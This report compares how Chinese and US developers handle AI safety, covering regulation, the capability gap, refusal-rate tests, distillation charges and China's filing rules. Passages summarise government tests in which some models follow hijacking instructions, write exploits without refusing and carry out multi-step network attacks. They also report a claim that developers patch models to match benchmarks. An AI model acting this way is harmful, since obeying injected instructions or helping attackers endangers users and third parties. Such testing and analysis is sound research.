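# AI safety priorities of Chinese and US developers, and how to show whether they differ

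## The developers, their regulators and what "safety" means in each country

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Both governments and many researchers worry about the harm such models could do. People often claim that Chinese developers focus less on safety than American ones do. Whether that is true depends on which developers are compared, what "safety" covers and what counts as focusing on it, which people who make or deny the claim tend not to specify.

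### The developers

The American developers are five companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, is based in London but counts as American here because its parent company is American. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Elon Musk's company xAI, which some press reports from 2026 call SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

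The seven Chinese companies are a more varied group. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) separates the start-ups from the large technology companies. DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model set off a fall in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia, the largest one-day loss in market value by any company in US stock market history. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models), Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and MiniMax are also start-ups. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have little computing power, and each puts most of it into a single flagship model. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a family of models, Qwen, in many sizes. Tencent and ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, are also large companies for which AI is one business among several.

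Shanghai AI Lab often comes up in the same discussions because it trains models and publishes safety research. It is a state-backed research institute, not a typical company. Its publications are evidence of what research the Chinese state pays for, but only weak evidence of what DeepSeek or ByteDance do before they release a model. The same caution applies to university groups and non-profits such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

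### Anquan, and the terms of the debate

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses only this word, while its official English version uses "AI safety and security". China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, pointed out in 2025 that a national standard uses the same word for a list of 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may therefore be about censorship, data leaks, weapons, or all three, so counting how often the word occurs is a poor way to measure concern about any one of them.

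Analysts disagree about how far "safety" in China has come to include the dangers that worry Western researchers. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see Chinese policy documents increasingly addressing those dangers. China Media Project replies that political control still comes first. Sheehan and Singer also write, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The remaining disagreement is over how much weight to give non-binding documents.

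Counting words works no better in English, because the second Trump administration avoids the term "safety", according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Naming the specific risk is more reliable. A *severe risk* is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, through either misuse or loss of control. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a weapon. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. *Content safety*, which is separate from severe risk, means preventing outputs that a law or regulator forbids, which in China include politically forbidden speech.

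The same subject can fall under either heading. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a test suite from CAICT, a think tank with ties to the Chinese state, that at first placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. A tester using that classification checks whether the model produces forbidden text. US government documents of the time focused instead on whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical weapon than it would be with the internet alone. This second kind of test is a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which establishes whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. A model could pass the first kind of test by refusing to discuss hazardous chemicals and still have the knowledge that the second is designed to detect.

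A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse, or they can filter its outputs. They describe this work in two main kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A *system card* is a report published with a particular model that describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards.

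An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, unlike most leading American ones. This affects safeguards because a filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover copies run elsewhere, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Company policy in one country, official approval in the other

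American developers work largely under policies they wrote themselves, though some states have begun to turn parts of those policies into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Neither California's law nor New York's requires official approval before a release. California requires a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing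 AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.1 model of August 2025 with 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twenty-eighth of the threshold. On those figures, neither company would have had to publish a framework even if it had been based in California.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) must approve a public chatbot before launch, through a procedure known as filing. Sheehan and Singer describe the CAC as the country's most powerful authority over the internet, data and AI. Much of the detail is in national standards, which TC260, a committee under the CAC, draws up with universities and companies. Ten of the 17 signatories of the December 2024 pledge contributed to the standards containing the 31 risks. So far, severe risks appear mainly in guidance. In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency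 response centre issued a second version of their non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The first version, published in 2024, is a precedent. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in effect.

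A Chinese company may thus do a great deal of *anquan* work because it could not launch otherwise, while an American company may publish a framework because California requires one. Outsiders can learn little from this compliance about what either company would do voluntarily.

### How far Chinese models trail the American frontier

Most estimates put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates compare. Epoch AI's series goes back furthest. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, which runs its own tests, placed DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in the spring of 2026. In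 July it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model, to be level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in the same month, and for a few weeks the gap with American models seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based that verdict partly on a public ranking in which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported in September that the model had dropped from third place to ninth on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, as newer American models came out. Government testers had found a large gap in cyber skills from the start. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary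 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in about 20.

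The figures from the autumn of 2026 vary more widely. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months. That number is partly a forecast, based on the assumption that American limits on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) will slow Chinese developers further. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model now scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although a recent change in the index's method had put the Chinese models somewhat further behind.

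However, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on one benchmark in a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. A 3% difference in score cannot be converted into months of lag, and if the sixth-placed model comes so close, the test may no longer distinguish between strong models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November trial by a security company, A Security, in which the same DeepSeek model found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications built for the test, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The trial was narrow and included no Anthropic model, but it suggests that the lag varies by task.

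Epoch AI is also the source of a four-month figure, but that figure measures the gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026, regardless of the developer's country. It overlaps with the gap between US and Chinese models because the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese. For general capability in late 2026, six to eight months seems the most defensible estimate of the US-China gap. Results in cyber work vary too widely to support a single number.

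The lag matters because testing for severe harm makes sense only once a model might be able to cause it. Safety frameworks reflect this by setting duties that begin when a model nears a given capability level. A developer whose model is well short of that level can skip expensive tests without being careless, so a lack of such tests in China in 2023 or 2024 would be poor evidence about developers' priorities.

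By 2026, lagging behind was a weaker excuse for not testing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer seven months behind reaches roughly that level of capability in 2026. Some doubt remains, because a model can match another overall and still be weaker in biology, and CAISI checked only how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, not whether the answers were right. Still, a lag of this size can explain only why a company starts testing some months later than its American rivals, not why it would continue not to test. Because of the lag, models should also be compared by capability rather than by date. What Z.ai published with GLM-5.2 should be compared with what OpenAI published with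 GPT-5.2, not with the system card of OpenAI's newest model.

### Four kinds of evidence

The claim that "country A's developers focus less on safety" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. It can be about the companies' *stated priorities* in pledges, policy papers and speeches, or about their *published practice*, meaning what they release for others to check, especially frameworks and system cards. It can also be about *measured model behaviour*, which is what testers find when they run the model. Finally, it can be about *effort inside the company*, which includes the people, computing power and time that go into safety work, and whether anyone there can delay a release. Outsiders see very little of this internal effort, though it is arguably what most people mean by "focus".

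GLM-5.2 shows how much a developer's safety reporting can leave out about its model's behaviour. Z.ai reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards, or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. These tests cannot show how much safety work Z.ai did, because the refusals may come from deliberate work at the company or partly from training data produced by other companies' models.

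Stated priorities are just as loosely related to practice. The December 2024 pledge commits its signatories to red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to give harmful answers. China's national standard also requires red-teaming, with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that companies must update every month. China Media Project found that political content comes first among the risks those questions cover. A company could run these tests as required, and claim with some justification to have kept its pledge, without testing whether its model can help make a weapon.

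Safety effort is hard to compare even where numbers exist, because the companies differ in size. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had one twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. If both companies had put a tenth of their staff on safety, Anthropic's team would have been twenty times as large and could have published far more, even though their priorities were the same. A larger American output may therefore reflect company size as much as concern about safety. However, the severe risks are not smaller because a company has fewer staff, so someone who cares about the outcome may reasonably look at the absolute amount of safety work rather than the share.

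For all these kinds of evidence, it also matters which organizations produced it. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, labelling each by the type of body that issued it. Companies issued 13 of the 30 Chinese documents but only three of the 14 American ones, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The collection has no documents from Meta or xAI, so its findings about "US developers" cover only three companies, which may well be the ones that write most about severe risks.

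## The view that Chinese developers do less about severe risks

Executives at American AI companies and analysts in Washington have accused Chinese developers of neglecting severe risks. The most detailed accusation comes from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) calls capable Chinese models "recklessly permissive by default" and writes that their developers "systematically underinvest in guardrails" against harmful cyber requests. He also writes that the developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks.

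### The argument of "Red Lines"

Remler sorts the risks that Chinese AI poses to the United States into three domains. The kinetic domain covers military uses, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The cognitive domain covers censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage. The economic-technological domain covers industrial dominance and other countries' dependence on Chinese models. In each domain, harm can come from the Chinese state's own use of the models or from their spread abroad.

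Much of this has little to do with how careful a developer is. If Alibaba's models helped the Chinese army plan its logistics, better safeguards against questions about bioweapons wouldn't change that. Remler also mostly sets aside loss of control, because it may not be specific to Chinese systems. His evidence on how developers handle severe risks therefore covers misuse in cyber operations and biology, and how easily attackers can hijack the models.

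On cyber operations, Remler relies partly on CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises. DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking could handle routine security tests but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. Remler thought Chinese models could overcome this limitation during 2026. He adds that R1 refuses harmful cyber requests less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, "despite matching their technical capabilities". It is hard to believe that R1 matches Opus 4.5, since Remler places GPT-5, an older model than Opus 4.5, well ahead of R1 on CyBench. On hijacking, he cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

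R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human average of 22.6%, but Remler points out that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks. On a benchmark of questions about harmful uses of biology, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6% in later releases. The rate for ByteDance's Doubao models fell from 96% to 7%, and for MiniMax's models from 34% to less than 1%. Remler links these drops to the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He writes that refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drops, which suggests to him that developers patch their models to match published scores.

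These numbers suggest that developers have done some work on severe risks. A model that refuses 98% of such questions has presumably had some training to refuse them, and Remler himself reports high refusal rates for Alibaba's Qwen3 and for Kimi K2 Thinking. The numbers support the criticism that several companies let safeguards lapse when they changed how they built their models and were slow to restore them, but not the broader claim that developers have done nothing. Because Remler compares these models only with their own predecessors, the numbers cannot show whether American companies avoided the same problem.

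All six of Remler's recommendations are for the US government, and most involve gathering more information. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, report on China's AI industry twice a year, and write testing guidelines for American cloud companies that host Chinese models. The Energy Department would run classified tests, the government's cybersecurity agency would issue warnings, and the State Department would convene a group of allies every month. Remler sees these steps as a complement to harsher measures, such as tighter export controls. He calls proposals to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety.

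The emphasis on testing reflects how little evidence there is. Remler complains that many of the most rigorous Western studies of cyber and biological risk leave out Chinese models, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had never mentioned one in its publications. The institute and CAISI have since tested Kimi K3, but only for cyber capabilities.

### Amodei's remark about DeepSeek

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known charge against a single company. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, about a test of whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is not on Google or easily found in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing it.

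He gave no scores and did not name the models that had done better. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report, adds that he did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, and that neither company answered TechCrunch's questions. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since they could point people towards dangerous knowledge, but naming the model and giving its score would have carried much less risk. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic tested DeepSeek's app or a downloaded copy of the model, or how much worse it did than the others.

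Amodei also said that he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", although they might be later that year or the next. If he was right, DeepSeek had left out safeguards that its model did not yet urgently need, which is less serious than releasing a dangerous model. His remarks also do not show what the company did as its models improved. He advised DeepSeek to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy to see it copy Anthropic's methods for making AI systems more reliable.

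### Models trained on the outputs of American models

A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and using the results to improve their own models. More broadly, it wrote that models built through such distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies put in place against bioweapons work and cyberattacks. OpenAI made a similar claim to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI said that safeguards are often lost when developers copy capabilities, and it named biology and chemistry as areas where this could lead to misuse.

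The reasoning is plausible because a model learns from distillation only what the copied exchanges contain. Anthropic reports that the three companies mainly targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use, and such exchanges include few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. Distillation also does not copy any filters that run outside the model, on Anthropic's servers.

However, Anthropic published no test of the copied models' safeguards. Distillation can also teach a model to refuse if the exchanges include refusals, which is one possible explanation for the refusals CAISI found in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A developer can then add its own safeguards after distilling. Finding out whether DeepSeek or Moonshot did so requires examining their models, because the origin of the training data doesn't show it.

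Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, in some of its requests, asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was probably training its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model for its content-safety work.

More companies have been accused since then. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026, and by September it referred to seven Chinese laboratories. That month three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale distillation", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that in October Anthropic cited Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 as another example.

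The charge does not apply to every Chinese developer. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers in 2023 from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Chinese companies are also not the only ones that train on other developers' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If distillation removes safeguards, it presumably does so for American developers too.

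### Safety work as information control

China Media Project separately questions whether the safety work described in Chinese pledges and standards deals with severe risks at all. It was responding to Western optimism, including from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer, at Carnegie, had seen "a surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers in the December 2024 pledge.

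China Media Project examined a set of sample test questions marketed as a supplement to China's national standard. A body that played a key role in drafting the standard helped write them. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. The group also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 named none and instead praised the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Remler similarly concludes that China's AI governance framework "is not about safety in the Western sense".

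A few prompts can show that a model has had political training, but not how much of the company's effort went into it. A developer can train the same model both to avoid questions about Uyghurs and to refuse questions about pathogens. China Media Project acknowledges that Chinese companies have internal standards, which vary, and it supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. But its argument weakens any defence of Chinese developers that rests on the pledge or on filing.

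### The case in premises

These charges combine into one argument. The label on each premise says what it is about.

1. *Publication:* Chinese developers publish little or nothing about testing their models for severe risks, while leading American developers publish such tests regularly.
2. *Publication:* The standards and pledges that Chinese developers point to as safety work deal largely with political content.
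3. *Model behaviour:* Chinese models refuse harmful requests less often than comparable American models do, and attackers can hijack them more easily.
4. *Model behaviour:* Models trained on the outputs of American models acquire capabilities without the safeguards.
5. *Release policy:* Chinese developers release most of their leading models as open weights, which lets users remove whatever safeguards the models have.

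*Conclusion:* Chinese developers do less than American developers about severe risks.

The premises support the argument more strongly together than any one does alone. A company could test thoroughly and publish nothing, but its models should then refuse dangerous requests fairly reliably. If they refuse few of them, neglect becomes the more likely explanation. The claim about distilled models adds the least support, because nobody making it has published a test comparing a copy's safeguards with the original's.

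The conclusion is also broader than the evidence. It is about Chinese developers in general, but the cyber refusals and Amodei's test concern DeepSeek, and the collapse in biological refusals concerns Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax. Remler's list of the seven leading developers includes Baidu in the summary but ByteDance in the main text. To support a claim about the whole group, testers would have to put the same questions to all seven companies' models and to American models of similar capability.

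### What the speakers stand to gain

Almost everyone who makes this case has a reason to want it believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Tom's Hardware notes that American laboratories have invested heavily in their models and don't want a Chinese developer to extract that value and give it away. CGTN's *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to act against DeepSeek, which it called a "significant risk". CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and has its own reasons for publicising the letter. Remler worked on AI policy at the State Department and now writes for a CNAS programme whose stated purpose is to secure America's technological edge. His report acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, and CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control.

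Several of these statements also support export controls. In the interview in which he criticised DeepSeek, Amodei called for a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China and presented the controls as a safety measure. He argued that if the United States were two years ahead, its companies could spend six months of that lead making their models safe, whereas in an even race neither side could risk slowing down. Anthropic later wrote that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because doing it at scale also takes advanced chips. Safety and commercial motives both lead to this policy, so a reader cannot separate them here.

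People who stand to gain from a claim have a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so their word alone counts for less. The claim may still be correct, and the people with the most to gain may be the only ones in a position to know. Their interest matters less when others can repeat the work. Any qualified laboratory can download R1 and test its answers on biology, so nobody has to rely on Amodei's word. Anthropic holds the account records behind the distillation charge, so outsiders have to take much more on trust. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to establish a later round of accusations.

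Some of what these speakers said weakens their own case and deserves more trust for that reason. Amodei said he thought current models were not yet dangerous, and Remler noted that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking had high refusal rates.

### Replies from China

Most of the replies question the accusers' motives. After Amodei's interview, Chinese bloggers accused him of double standards for calling DeepSeek unsafe while inviting its engineers to work in America. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated several of their posts. One writer agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another thought Amodei put containing China ahead of safety. These commentators do not speak for DeepSeek.

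The Chinese government has called the American claims about distillation "unfounded accusations" and said that the technique is common across the industry, Financial Express reported. It also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published a defence of the company, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who described Anthropic's accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

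The argument that distillation is common is a partial defense against the charge of theft, though Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate and objects to fraudulent accounts and to copying by competitors. The argument is irrelevant to the charge about safeguards. A company could rebut that charge by publishing how often its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but none of these replies included such a figure.

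## The view that Chinese developers answer to the state and put other risks first

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders defended their companies' safety work more directly, arguing that Chinese companies reduce AI risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them from a Western perspective. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, a story from the South China Morning Post, reports that they stressed cultural context. tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, an account written partly with AI, adds that they complained that Western critics overlook the nuances of the Chinese approach. The tech360.tv account names none of the insiders and cites no test result or company policy to support their claim.

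The same account names a critic, former DeepSeek researcher Tu Jinhao, who said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had crowded out safety work in China because most computing power went into training models. Testimony about safety work inside companies is rare, but this comes from one former employee speaking in general terms.

One version of the defence is that Chinese developers answer to regulators, that the regulators have put other risks first, and that the companies take those risks seriously. Outsiders can check this version, whereas cultural context is too vague to test. Z.ai described its duties this way when it filed for its Hong Kong listing, warning investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI rules, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report. Among other things, the rules made the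 company a gatekeeper against information that the government considers illegal, and Z.ai could not promise that regulators would always find it compliant.

Trust in the state's power also makes loss of control seem less urgent. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* cites China's record of policing the internet and locking down whole cities during the pandemic. However, a shutdown in China wouldn't stop copies of a model running abroad or take back weapon instructions that a model had already given someone.

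### The steps before a public launch

The legal basis for the filing procedure is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and other departments issued them on 10 July 2023, effective 15 August, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general-purpose chatbots open to the public.

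An earlier draft would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls. That would have set developers back by months, because they trained on the wider internet, including Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain information censored in China. The Star reports that the final text applied the controls only to output the general public can see.

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China goes through roughly these steps:

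1. It establishes whether it will offer the service to the public in mainland China. If it will not, the Measures do not apply.
2. It checks its training data for forbidden content and removes what it finds.
3. It trains the model to avoid the listed risks, and sets up filters for users' questions and the model's answers.
4. It carries out a security assessment, using samples of the training data and banks of test questions.
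5. It submits the documentation to the regulator, including its lists of forbidden keywords and its test questions.
6. After approval it can open the service, but it must continue to monitor it and update the question bank.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), technical document TC260-003, sets out how to do the assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the yardstick for the assessment under Article 17. Companies use it to test themselves, and regulators can use it to judge the result.

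A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, calls it a de facto requirement because companies must submit the matching documents when they register. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from an American non-profit, says regulators consult the standard when they judge whether a company has obeyed the binding Measures, so a company that falls short of the standard risks breaking the Measures. Penalties under China's various AI and data rules include suspension of the service, removal from app stores and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

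### What counts as a pass

The 31 risks fall into five categories. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or spreading pornography or false information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. Five cover commercial misconduct, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and seven cover harm to people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers from services with special safety needs, such as medical advice or the control of machinery.

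The checks begin with the sources of the training data. If more than 5% of the material from one source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source. TC260 thus brought back part of the control over training data that the CAC had dropped from the Measures, though in a form that developers could live with. After that, the company takes samples of the data and of the model's answers. TC260-003 set these minimum samples and pass marks:

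| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 questions answered |
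| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 questions refused |

The company draws the 1,000 questions from the main bank of at least 2,000. The other two banks must hold at least 500 questions each. One of them contains questions that the model should not refuse, on topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without this bank, a company could pass by training its model to decline anything that sounds political.

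TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* defines the pass rate as the share of answers that contain none of the 31 risks. The pass rate must be at least 90%, so a sample of 1,000 answers can include 100 failures, but a 101st would cause the application to fail, at least on paper. Chance affects results near this limit. A model that fails 9% of all possible questions would still fall short in about one sample in eight, and a model that fails 11% would pass in about one sample in six.

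The bigger weakness is that the main test counts all failures together. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32. A model could then fail every question on three of the risks, about 97 in all, and still pass. The refusal test is stricter, but it also allows 15 wrong answers regardless of how much harm each could do. Counting failures this way may be tolerable for offensive remarks, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers, but it is a poor way to test for help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer may be enough.

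The 2025 standard kept most of the core provisions, according to AI Safety in China, and companies must now also test in other languages if their service supports them. A companion standard on data annotation, the labelling of examples by people, requires at least 200 training examples for each risk. But it cut the share of annotations that must serve safety from 30% in the draft to 3%. *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) puts the list of risks and the assessment methods in "informative" annexes, which are formally reference material. The annex on assessment methods fills more than half of the standard's 22 pages.

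Companies need staff, data and computing time to meet these substantial duties, so the claim that Chinese developers do little safety work is wrong if "safety" includes content safety. In The Star, Singer contrasts China's rules with California's law, which requires companies to plan for a model escaping human control or causing many deaths.

### Labels and companions

Two newer sets of rules target harms that have little to do with political speech. Since 1 September 2025, a regulation and a mandatory technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), have required providers to label AI-generated content. The standard describes explicit labels that users can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording, and implicit labels hidden in the file's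 data, where software can find them.

The main harm here is deception, for example through a forged video or a cloned voice. The hidden label also helps platforms and authorities trace a file to the service that produced it, so it serves state control as well as consumer protection.

The second set of rules covers AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares this version with the December 2025 draft. The rules apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and Article 2 exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants.

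Under Article 13, a provider must intervene when a user is at serious risk, for instance of suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation. But the final version is stricter than the draft for children. Article 14 requires separate modes for different age groups and parental consent for users under 14. It also bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors. Article 8 forbids content for minors that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour or provoke extreme emotions.

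The harms are emotional dependence, self-harm and damage to children, and they are not limited to China. The Future of Life Institute lists lawsuits in the United States alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and other companies contributed to users' suicides. Chinese developers now face detailed national rules on these harms. Those rules are the best evidence for the claim that Chinese developers put different risks first without caring less about safety overall. It is too early to tell whether companies obey the rules or whether fewer people come to harm.

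### What the procedure leaves out

The filing procedure applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally, for research or to write its own software, without filing it. This makes sense for content safety, because employees are not the audience censors worry about. But it is a serious omission for severe risks, because a capable model could break into other systems or act against its developers' intentions before anyone outside the company has used it.

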